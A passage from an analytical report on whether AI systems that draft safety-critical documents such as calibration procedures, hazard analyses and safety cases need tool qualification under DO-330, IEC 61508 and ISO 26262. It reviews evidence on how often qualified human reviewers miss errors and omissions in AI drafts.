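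An organisation that practises exclusion by consequence considers only how bad a failure would be and does not trace what happens to an error in a draft. Under this rule, a compiler would be as acceptable as a drafting AI, because a compiler makes no decisions and a qualified engineer approves the finished software.

A plant that excludes AI by consequence and a plant that follows the tool standards can still work the same way, with the model drafting text and an engineer reviewing it. The aviation and car standards allow this because they let people use an unqualified tool if they check its output. But a plant that follows the tool standards has to claim that the check works, and it loses its exemption if it stops checking. A plant that excludes AI by consequence makes no such claim, so its paperwork stays the same even if the reviews get shorter.

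### The calibration procedure under each scheme

These schemes can apply only by analogy to the procedure with the missing valve check, because technicians, rather than a computer, carry it out.

Krauss and colleagues worked through a similar case. They had built SAHRA, a program that stores the results of a hazard analysis, such as the ways a controller's action could become unsafe and the safety requirements that follow. Like a procedure, this material is written for people. They rated the program under four uses:

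1. A person checks all of its output for correctness and completeness. No scheme then requires qualification, but quality assurance has to make sure that nobody uses unchecked output.
2. The data goes automatically into another engineering tool with no manual check. In the car industry the rating may now be anything from TCL1 to TCL3, depending on what error detection exists. In aviation, they chose criterion 2 because a verification step had gone. They found no clear guidance in IEC 61508 or the railway standard, where the class would apparently still be T1, and recommended T2.
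3. Engineers use the data to verify a design. The program is then a verification tool, T2 under IEC 61508.
4. Another program generates code from the data, which makes it T3.

The same software can therefore need no qualification or fall into the strictest class, depending on its use. Likewise, asking for a drafting AI's rating is pointless without saying what the plant does with its text.

Suppose the trip needs SIL 3 and a drafting AI reformats its calibration procedure. Dropping the valve check introduces an error that can disable the trip, so the impact under ISO 26262 is TI2. In the IEC draft, the nearest class is TIC3, because the model transforms one text into another automatically and can introduce an error as it does so. The rest depends on the engineer who signs:

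| Scheme | Someone checks every draft thoroughly | The plant drops or reduces the check |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | No qualification | Qualification at a level that depends on the criterion |
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | T1 | Apparently still T1; Krauss and colleagues would recommend T2 |
| IEC 61508, draft third edition | TUS 1 | TUS 2 or TUS 3 |
| ISO 26262 | TCL1 | TCL2 or TCL3 |

The aviation entry is vague because the analogy can be drawn in two ways. If the procedure is a kind of program that the technician carries out, the AI's output is part of the product, so criterion 1 applies and the most critical level requires TQL-1. If the procedure is only a document that supports the product, criterion 2 is the closer fit, and the same level requires TQL-4. The first analogy seems better for calibration, since the technicians in the example followed the procedure on all three switches.

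Some uses of drafting AI fit the criteria for tools that can miss errors better than those for tools that can introduce them. When Nuclearn's platform validates a procedure that a person wrote, it acts as a verification tool and can miss an existing fault. A draft 50.59 screening can also lead the engineer who accepts it to skip the full evaluation. This resembles criterion 2, where the output of one check justifies dropping another.

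By the nuclear industry's own descriptions, its drafting tools belong in the middle column of the table. Users who check and edit everything before submission, as Nuclearn's Vincent described, are treating the platform as an unqualified tool. But the three nuclear regulators advise starting from the existing standards for software tools. A plant that followed this advice and opened the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 would find a text editor among the examples of T1, and might conclude that it had nothing more to do.

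### When the editor proposes the words

A drafting AI resembles a text editor closely enough that the comparison deserves a proper answer. It often runs inside one, its output is a document, and a person can change any word.

A text editor is harmless mainly because its user already knows what the text should be. If an engineer typed "confirm that the isolation valve is open" and the editor lost the line, the engineer would see the gap. Editors' faults also tend to be obvious, since a damaged file usually contains garbled characters or lacks a whole page. A bug is very unlikely to remove a single safety step and leave a paragraph that still reads well.

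When an AI drafts the text, the engineer reads it before forming their own view of what it should say. They have nothing to compare the draft with unless they go back to the source documents and work out what it should contain. It is not unusual for a language model to write a well-worded paragraph that leaves out a step.

The lowest class in the IEC draft is for tools whose errors are negligible compared to human errors. A text editor fits this class, because nearly every mistake in a typed procedure is the typist's. When a model writes a procedure and an engineer lightly corrects it, most of the remaining mistakes will be the model's. They may be fewer than a human author would have made, quite possibly so for current models on routine text. But they would not be negligible compared to the human errors in the document, because the human wrote so little of it.

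The boundary between editing and proposing content is blurred. A spelling checker that changes "unisolate" to "isolate" reverses an instruction. An engineer might instead dictate every step and have a model correct only the grammar, which is close to ordinary editing if the engineer then compares the result with the dictation. The useful test is whether the tool can change what the reader is instructed to do. In the valve example, plant staff asked only for a new format, which sounds like editing, but the model removed a step by merging the last few lines.

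Krauss and colleagues warn against rating a tool by its category, because modern tools combine functions. A modelling program with a built-in checker is a verification tool whenever someone relies on the checker. By the same reasoning, a word processor with a drafting AI is a T1 tool while the engineer types, but no longer one when the engineer has the AI write the next paragraph.

### Credit for review

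A plant that skips qualifying a tool because someone checks its output is taking credit for review. This is legitimate, and engineering would be very slow without it, but the plant has to justify the credit. Saying that "a qualified person approves the draft" is too general. The plant has to name the check and the errors it can catch.

Several checks might apply to the calibration procedure. A program can compare every part number in the draft with the plant's equipment list, which will reliably find wrong part numbers but never a missing step. An engineer who reads the draft on its own will probably notice a false or strange statement, but will notice that the valve check is missing only if they remember it used to be there. An engineer who compares the draft with the old procedure step by step will find the omission, provided the old procedure included the valve check and the engineer is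 still concentrating by the last page. Two technicians who try out the draft at the vessel might well miss the omission, because experienced people would open the valve out of habit.

Of these checks, only the comparison with the old text clearly fits the IEC draft's description of TD1, in which people detect errors on the tool's direct input and output. Reading the AI's draft alone involves only the output. A test after calibration that required the switches to respond to the real pressure in the vessel would be closer to TD2. It would reveal the shut valves, but only after the faulty procedure had gone into use.

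A plant can therefore deserve full credit for catching one kind of error and none for another, and it would be wrong to average the two. If the check on part numbers is excellent but the check for missing steps is weak, a missing step can still reach the trip, and the rating should reflect the weak check. ISO 26262 attaches no figures to "high" or "medium" confidence, so a plant that claims TD1 needs a measured miss rate for the errors that matter.

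The credit also limits how much time the AI can save. One Nuclearn customer halved its time for preparing procedures. The plant has lost nothing if the saving came from typing and formatting, but if it came from reading less closely, the plant has reduced a check, which is what triggers qualification in aviation. Checking every step against the old text takes a long time, and it is the part of the job a busy team would most like the AI to eliminate.

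Using a model to write a procedure removes a check, even if the review is as good as before. When an engineer writes the procedure and a colleague approves it, two people who know the plant have gone through every step. If a model writes it instead, only the engineer who approves it has done so. A better first draft might make up for the loss.

### Software rules for ordinary prose

A sceptic could object that this stretches the standards too far, because they were written with compilers and test programs in mind. Krauss and colleagues acknowledge that most of the standards they reviewed require qualification only for tools that support software development, and that one can argue the requirements do not apply to system-level analysis. Pothon notes that DO-178C itself does not cover whether the software requirements are the right ones, because that belongs to the earlier system processes.

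Under IEC 61508, the user of a T3 tool needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. For a compiler, the definition of the programming language determines whether a translation is correct. No specification defines which paragraph a language model should write about a pressure switch, and two good engineers would write different ones. Qualifying a model as if it were a compiler might therefore produce a lot of documentation without improving safety much.

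This is a good reason to doubt that the methods for qualifying compilers will work on language models, but a much weaker reason to skip the classification. The classification depends on where an error could go, so it would be the same for a compiler, a model or a spreadsheet. If a drafting AI turns out to be nearly impossible to qualify, the aviation and car schemes already allow the user to keep the checks and claim no credit for the tool.

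The engineers behind these standards also recognized that text can cause harm. IEC lists incorrect specifications first among the causes of dangerous failures, and EL-Sayed includes incorrect test procedures and an ambiguous operational manual among the sources of systematic faults. AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* includes programs that help engineers specify software among the tools it discusses. One of Pothon's examples of a criterion 3 tool turns test cases into test procedures, and the manufacturer claims credit only for the procedures being correct. Krauss and colleagues quote a passage in DO-330 that offers the document for use in other domains, including safety assessment processes, and they argue that engineers should assess every tool that supports the development of a safety-related system.

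However, Pothon explains that each industry that adopts DO-330 has to define its own criteria and decide which qualification level follows from them. Until the nuclear or drug industry does this for documents, calling a drafting AI "TQL-4" would mean very little.

The standards have always controlled requirements and design documents by controlling the people who produce them. A competent engineer writes the document, and another competent person verifies it. The editor could be rated T1 because the rules for staff already covered the author's competence. Those rules are getting stricter, and IEC lists more detailed requirements on the competence of people among the changes in the third edition of Part 1. A drafting AI does much of the author's work, but an assessor who applied the standards as written would find no training record for it under the rules for staff and would classify it as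 a text editor under the rules for tools.

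## How often qualified people catch errors in AI drafts

A drafting AI can go without its own assurance only if qualified reviewers catch nearly all of its serious errors. Researchers measure the miss rate by seeding drafts with known errors. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where AI already drafts patient messages, consultation notes and scan reports for doctors to sign.

### Eighteen messages, four of them wrong

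The closest match to an engineer signing a draft procedure is a simulation that Joshua Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington and gave them 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review, edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

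- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a generic answer about stomach viruses, when the patient was a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of these errors, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one of them dealt with all four.

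Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% edited the draft but left the error in. A plant that counts edits as proof of careful review could be badly misled.

The physicians' impressions were no better a guide. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the accurate drafts may have contributed to the missed errors, because people tend to become less vigilant as a system proves more reliable. They also mention burnout and people's habit of settling on a plausible answer they have been given.

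The experiment has several limits. With 20 people, 13 misses are consistent with a true miss rate of about 43% to 82% (a 95% interval). The patients weren't real, so a physician who might have called the child's family in real practice had less reason to worry. Four faulty drafts in 18 is a high share if the errors are serious. If the researchers are right about vigilance, reviewers would miss an even larger share of serious errors where those errors are rarer.

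The lack of a comparison group matters more for a plant. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the child's diabetes when writing a reply from scratch. The experiment shows that the physicians' review caught errors unreliably, but it can't show that the drafts made their replies worse.

### How much editing a draft needs

A much larger project at Dartmouth College measured how far AI drafts differ from what clinicians write. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians from one hospital's message portal. They set aside about 144,000 for training models and tested the drafts on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages.

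For each test message they had a clinician's reply, and a separate language model compared it with the AI draft sentence by sentence. This gave two figures. Precision, *P*, is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall, *R*, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The researchers combined the two into a single score:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

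The best commercial model that Seegmiller and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and an average score of 0.26. They take this to mean that the draft would save about 26% of the editing. When they used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the saving was slightly lower, at 24%. Two competent people can evidently answer the same message very differently, so a large edit doesn't necessarily mean that the draft was wrong.

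Some of the differences are relevant to safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special training or prompting did so in 2%. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

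Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, guesses that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if clinicians needed to edit less than 30% of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, was far from that threshold. Newer models may be closer, though disagreement between clinicians limits how well one draft can suit all of them.

The study provides no miss rate, because no clinician in it reviewed a draft. The hospital did not use these models for live messages, and the scores are based on the assumption that a clinician would make every change needed to reach the reply they would have written unaided. The physicians in Biro's study did not do this, and when given a draft, most sent advice that few would defend if asked about it directly.

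Data from live use at Stanford provide slightly more direct evidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for errors in 1,570 drafts that clinicians had received at work. The model flagged at least one error in 307 of them, about one in five, although its list of errors included minor faults such as a lack of empathy. Clinicians had used only 132 of the drafts and discarded the rest. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for the discarded ones.

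This suggests that the clinicians were screening out faulty drafts, and did so best when the faults were easy to see. Incomplete answers and another patient's data were less common in the drafts they used. Missed escalations of care and some other subtle clinical errors were slightly more common in those drafts, as Chen and colleagues had expected. But the differences were around one percentage point or less, and the used drafts contained only 36 errors, so each difference depends on very few cases. The model's error labels also matched a physician's exactly on only half of 100 test messages, and the clinicians may have corrected some of the errors before sending.

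The Stanford clinicians could also ignore a draft and write their own reply, and they did so more than nine times out of ten. An engineer working through a backlog of procedures has less freedom to do that when management expects the AI to shorten the backlog.

### When finding errors is the task

People catch many more errors when their task is to look for them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues, who seeded 200 radiology reports with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while less senior radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. The fastest reader took about 25 seconds per report. GPT-4 caught 82.7%.

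In *RadMatch* (2026), four board-certified radiologists marked the errors in reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. The number they logged rose more slowly than the number planted:

| Errors planted in the report | Average errors logged per reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

The radiologists logged about 87% as many errors as the researchers had planted in the group of reports with the fewest errors, and about 70% as many in the group with the most. These figures assume that the average report in each group had the middle number of errors for that group. They are only rough catch rates, since some of the logged errors may not have been planted. The radiologists logged only three errors in 32 readings of clean reports, so false alarms were rare.

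AI drafts often contain errors for reviewers to catch, even when nobody has planted any. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite their own audit of three commercial AI tools that write up consultations. Of the 565 notes audited, 31.3% had at least one verified failure.

Gertz's senior radiologists missed about one in ten errors and Biro's physicians missed about two in three, although all of them were qualified to sign. The kind of error must explain part of the difference. A report that mentions the left lung in one line and the right in the next contradicts itself, but a physician has to make a diagnosis to see that an apparent stomach bug is really diabetes. The task probably matters too. Gertz's readers were proofreading, while Biro's physicians were clearing an inbox, where an edited reply completed the task even if it was wrong.

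To get the lower miss rate, a plant has to give its engineers error-finding as a separate task and allow time for it, which uses up some of the time the AI saved.

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had three readers write reports on 20 chest CT scans, combining drafting and checking as a radiologist would at work. The readers started from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft, and half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. With a draft, the median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds, and the final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 with the template.

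This is the most favourable result for exclusion by consequence, because the readers worked from faulty drafts and their final reports were no worse. But there were about eight errors in 30 reports against eleven in 29, which is too few to rule out a real difference in either direction. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the drafts, so the readers knew where to look. Several members of the team work part-time for a radiology AI company, and the team calls for a much larger trial.

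### Advice from a machine that is wrong

Training in how language models fail might help reviewers catch more errors. A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

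The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. They named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. These averages understate the effect, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the physicians did as well on those as the first group did, their rate on the three faulty cases was about

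2 × 76.1% − 90.5% ≈ 62%

In other words, the physicians would have gone wrong in nearly four in ten cases where the advice was wrong, and in about one in ten where it was right. Consultation was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger. The control group had good AI advice rather than none, so the trial cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without AI.

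Automation bias is much older than language models. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

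Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, and sometimes it seems to protect them completely from being misled. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a 2025 experiment with nine readers. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable on their own, but only 7 of 30 after the AI had marked a false finding. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. A plant's authorised reviewers may include both inexperienced and very experienced people, and a rule that requires only a "qualified" reviewer does not distinguish between them.

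Reviewers can also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. Hospitals often have two people read each mammogram in turn. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) looked at what the second reader did when the first opinion came from an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high with an AI first reader as with a human one. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because, at the chosen setting, it raised more false alarms than human first readers did, which left the second readers with more mistakes to correct.

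These last three experiments used images. A reader can look at a scan and form an opinion without reading the AI's output, which is harder when that output is the document being checked.

### Better on average

*Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to a language model did better on several patient care tasks and made safer decisions than physicians without it. They also spent more time on each case. The gains vary between studies. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone.

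The results of such trials and those of Biro and colleagues can both be true. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after using AI. Their average accuracy rose, but while 65 students improved, 26 got worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, which suggests that they couldn't tell whether its influence was good or bad. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a similar pattern among 223 healthcare professionals. They were far more likely to decide correctly when the AI's advice was correct, but less accurate than they were without AI when its advice was incorrect.

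The arithmetic is simple. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *c* the reviewer's accuracy in those cases, and *d* the reviewer's accuracy when the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy is then

*ac* + (1 − *a*)*d*

Suppose an engineer working alone gets 75% of some task right, whichever cases the AI would find hard. The AI is right 90% of the time, and the engineer reaches 95% accuracy with a correct draft but only 40% with a faulty one. These invented figures give an overall accuracy of 89.5%. In 1,000 cases, the errors would look like this:

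| | AI right (900 cases) | AI wrong (100 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the engineer alone | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Errors by the engineer with the AI | 45 | 60 | 105 |

The AI prevents more than half of all errors. But in the cases where it is wrong, errors more than double, and reviewers miss 60 of its 100 mistakes. A better model increases *a*, so the overall figure can keep improving even if reviewers get worse at catching the remaining mistakes.

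A plant with these figures would have good reason to use the AI, since 105 errors are better than 250. However, it could no longer argue that human review makes assurance of the AI unnecessary. The reviewer catches two in five of the AI's mistakes, and the improvement comes from drafts that were right to begin with. The plant would therefore have to assure the AI itself, by showing that the model is right 90% of the time on this kind of work and stays so after the vendor updates it.

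The remaining errors may also differ from those that people make. Supervisors and technicians know which mistakes their colleagues tend to make and look out for them, but they may not know a model's typical mistakes, at least in the first years.

Human drafts also contain errors. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) describes a large study of chest X-ray reports in which expert readers found missed findings in 18.5% of ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports. If a model's first draft is about as good as a person's, reviewers have about as many errors to catch as before. None of these figures settles whether they catch as many.

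Some evidence from real clinics suggests that doctors don't simply adopt what an AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial, compared the clinical notes of doctors who had an AI-generated assessment with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The trial is weaker evidence about doctors who sign AI drafts, because the doctors in it could base their notes on their own examination of the patient.

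### From the clinic to the engineering office

The physicians in Biro's study were answering routine messages, and the readers in Gertz's experiment could finish a report in under a minute. An engineer approving a calibration procedure may have days to review it, with the design documents available and a colleague to ask. The plant may also require a second signature and a trial run. These conditions should lower the miss rate, possibly by a lot.

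The medical evidence partly supports that hope. The physicians in Mitchell's account spent longer on their cases and did better, but those in the Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed bad advice fairly often. Reviewers also may not use all the time they have. An engineer with a week to approve 20 procedures may spend half an hour on each.

Some features of engineering work make review harder. A procedure can run to dozens of pages, while a reply to a patient fits on a screen. Feedback is also slower. A patient who gets bad advice may write again the next day, but a procedure that is missing its valve check can work for years before someone leaves a valve shut and the pressure rises. An engineer who misses such an error may never find out, and so has little chance to learn from it. A further problem is that short experiments can't show how reviewers change over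 months of reading mostly good drafts.

None of the experiments described here used a maintenance procedure, a specification or a safety case, and none gave reviewers days to check a draft, so a plant would have to guess how well the results apply to its own reviews. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 redrafted procedures contain a serious error. About two of those 20 would go into use if reviewers missed errors at the rate of Gertz's senior radiologists, and about 13 if they missed them at the rate of Biro's physicians.

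Even the better figure is modest by the standards of safety engineering. The senior radiologists missed 10.7% of errors, and a protection system that failed on that share of demands would fall just short of SIL 1, the lowest integrity level. SIL bands don't apply to a person reading a document, and a missed error in a procedure usually does harm only if something else also goes wrong. Still, a plant would not normally let a SIL 3 function depend on a single check with that miss rate without knowing what other safeguards were in place.

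Lawyers face a similar difficulty. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, describes the rate at which people catch incorrect output as the most critical rate. It also contains an objection to measuring that rate: each generated document is a particular piece of writing rather than a sample from a known population, so a judgement about one document does not generalise to the next. This is a fair point about legal briefs, and probably about safety cases, which are long and differ from site to site. It is less convincing for 1,000 calibration procedures with a common format and many of the same steps. A miss rate measured on those procedures would help predict how often people would miss errors in the next hundred, but would be of very little use for a safety case.

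Organisations' existing records are a poor substitute for such a measurement. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), 31 physicians used an AI tool to help create 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors such as omissions and hallucinations. These ratings can show which errors physicians notice, but not which ones they overlook. A plant's log of corrections to AI drafts has the same gap, so a month with no corrections could mean either that the drafts had no errors or that nobody was reading them closely.

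## What a draft leaves out

A reviewer can check a false statement against a source, but when a draft omits something relevant to safety, there is no statement to check. If a draft gives the wrong set point for the trip, an engineer can compare the number with the calculation. An engineer could have verified every sentence of the calibration procedure that lost its valve check and still signed it, even though the missing check made it dangerous.

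To find an omission, the reviewer needs a list of what the draft should contain. For a reformatted procedure, the old text serves as that list. A licensing chapter has a template, which gives the headings but not what belongs under them. A hazard analysis, the study that identifies what could go wrong with a system, has no such list because its purpose is to produce one.

In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory had three AI systems draft the same section of a nuclear safety document about a reactor test facility. They found both factual errors and omissions. A Microsoft tool running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave the leak limit for the containment building as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, when the design document had 5,500. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got the limit right but never mentioned the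 reactor protection system. The team gave its draft five out of five for factual correctness but three for completeness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the protection system in detail and scored five on everything.

Some omissions had causes that a reader could not see in the finished text. The Microsoft tool could not read tables or figures in its source documents, so the draft left out their contents. It also retrieved the sources in chunks. When the team removed the overlap between chunks, the draft covered the reactor and auxiliary buildings but did not reliably reach the cooling systems.

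### The company that was never told

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, relied on AI to know what the law required. FDA inspected its factory in October 2025 and sent a warning letter on 2 April 2026. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product, and had not reviewed these documents. It had also distributed drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. When the inspectors raised this, the owner said she had not known of the requirement because the AI agent never told her.

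FDA treated the missing review as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving documents that affect the product. It cited 21 CFR 211.100 for the missing validation. The firm had already stopped production. If it resumes production and uses AI, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". FDA also advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation.

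The letter shows that FDA regards AI-drafted specifications and procedures as part of quality control under existing rules. FDA did not have to decide whether drafting a specification is a critical use, the question that causes difficulty under the draft Annex 22. But nobody at Purolea reviewed the documents, so the case is not evidence that review fails. The inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, so the AI was not the firm's only problem.

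Hubmayr writes in *What You're Not Told by AI*, a commentary for the drug industry, that a professional-looking procedure can omit something as basic as process validation "and give no indication that anything is missing". He adds that nobody at the firm knew the rules well enough to recognise the errors. A reviewer who had never heard of process validation would have cleared the same documents. FDA's requirement protects patients only if the reviewer already knows what the documents should contain, which may be why FDA also wanted a consultant.

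### Reading a list and making one

An engineer working out how the high-pressure trip could fail has to trace the small pipe from the vessel towards the pressure switch, and comes to the isolation valve on the way. A finished list might name a stuck switch, a welded relay contact, a jammed relief valve and a wrong set point, but omit the isolation valve. An engineer reviewing that list can confirm that every cause on it is real without ever thinking about the isolation valve.

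Psychologists studied this effect in 1978 using fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault trees* reports that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". They also judged a cause to be more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. The study did not involve AI, and a human author's omissions are presumably just as hard to see, but when a human writes the list, at least one person has traced through the system it describes.

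Safety engineers put a lot of trust in systematic methods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without one, nobody can be highly certain that an analysis has found every significant risk. But the finished document is only indirect evidence that someone followed the method.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) suggests several reasons why an AI's list might make an engineer worse at finding missing hazards. The list implies what kind of thing counts as a hazard, so other kinds come to mind less easily. Checking the listed items is a bounded task with visible progress, while looking for unlisted ones has no clear end, so reviewers mostly check. An engineer who does think of another hazard may doubt it because it is not on the AI's list. Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole job. These explanations are plausible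 and fit the research on automation bias, but Siddique did not test them on safety engineers.

### AI-assisted hazard analysis

Chemical plants often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the plant part by part and asks what could cause each deviation, such as too much pressure, what would follow, and what safeguards exist. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four language models the same piping diagram and compared their worksheets with one by experts. All four worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' version, but only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid. A reviewer who judged the worksheets by general appearance would have been badly misled. Most of the safeguards the models proposed were procedures, which would make the plant depend even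 more on its documents.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of the 3,000 cases it collected from real car projects. Every case involved the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force the driver has not asked for. The models had to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk in a given driving situation. With a few worked examples, they scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk. For the chain of events leading to harm, the best score was 0.20. Another language model did the scoring, but its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs.

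Much of the trouble came from missing context. In one case the car was travelling at 40 km/h, and another vehicle was 33 metres ahead at 20 km/h. The engineers' description mentioned the distance and a downhill slope. The model wrote that the car accelerated on a straight urban road and hit the vehicle ahead. The model may not have been given the slope, which is not in the scenario as Wu and colleagues print it, but it was given the distance and left it out. The distance affects whether a driver can brake in time, which bears on one of the three ratings that determine the ASIL.

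A wrong rating can leave a hazard without a safety requirement. ISO 26262 has a grade below ASIL A, called QM, for hazards that need only ordinary quality management. Across the nine models, 14.9% of the cases that engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C came out as QM. When the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. A hazard wrongly rated QM stays on the list but leads to no safety requirement, so engineers who work from the requirements will not know that one is missing.

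Models have also struggled with STPA, a method for finding potential accidents caused by unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a related method on their own. Both failed to use systems thinking, which is central to these methods, and neither built properly on its own earlier answers.

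These studies give more evidence about the quality of what models write than about the share of known hazards the models miss. The Idaho study has the best evidence on whether experts notice what is missing. Nuclear safety analysts reviewed a whole chapter written by the Microsoft tool and found that it lacked critical information about the facility and had few numbers. One wrote that it "fails to clearly delineate safety classification or system boundaries". They still estimated that the tool would halve the time needed to produce the document.

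This is encouraging, because these analysts evidently knew what such a chapter should contain. But a single missing cause of failure would be harder to spot than a near-total lack of numbers. Nobody had counted the omissions beforehand, so we can't tell from the study how many the analysts overlooked. None of these studies had engineers review a hazard list from which researchers had deliberately removed known hazards. The miss rates from medicine mostly concern errors that were visible in the draft, and there is little reason to expect reviewers to be better at catching omissions.

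### Is writing the argument part of the analysis?

Graydon and Lehman (2025), two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, found 14 works on using language models for safety arguments, the reasoning at the centre of a safety case. Their paper, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, reports that only eight of these works described a test of whether the idea worked. Some researchers quizzed a model about the notation for such arguments, although the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce something people had already written.

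In one such test, a model looked for reasons to doubt 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. It fully identified more than half of the doubts that people had raised, but found the rest only partly or not at all. The successes are hard to interpret because the published examples were older than the models and may have been in their training data. The examples were also small and came from academic papers. Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was no evidence that this ability extends to full safety arguments in any industry.

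Graydon and Lehman also object that most of the work in a safety argument is thinking, so automating the typing saves little. An engineer who tries to support a claim may discover that the evidence is too thin, or find a test result that contradicts it, and go back to the designers. If engineers make such discoveries while writing, a plant that gives the writing to an AI loses some of the analysis, even if the finished text is identical. Graydon and Lehman list 14 questions that researchers still need to answer, including how automation affects noticing counterevidence and seeking more evidence. The engineer still supervises the AI, but they point out that supervising is a different task and that nobody knows how well people do it.

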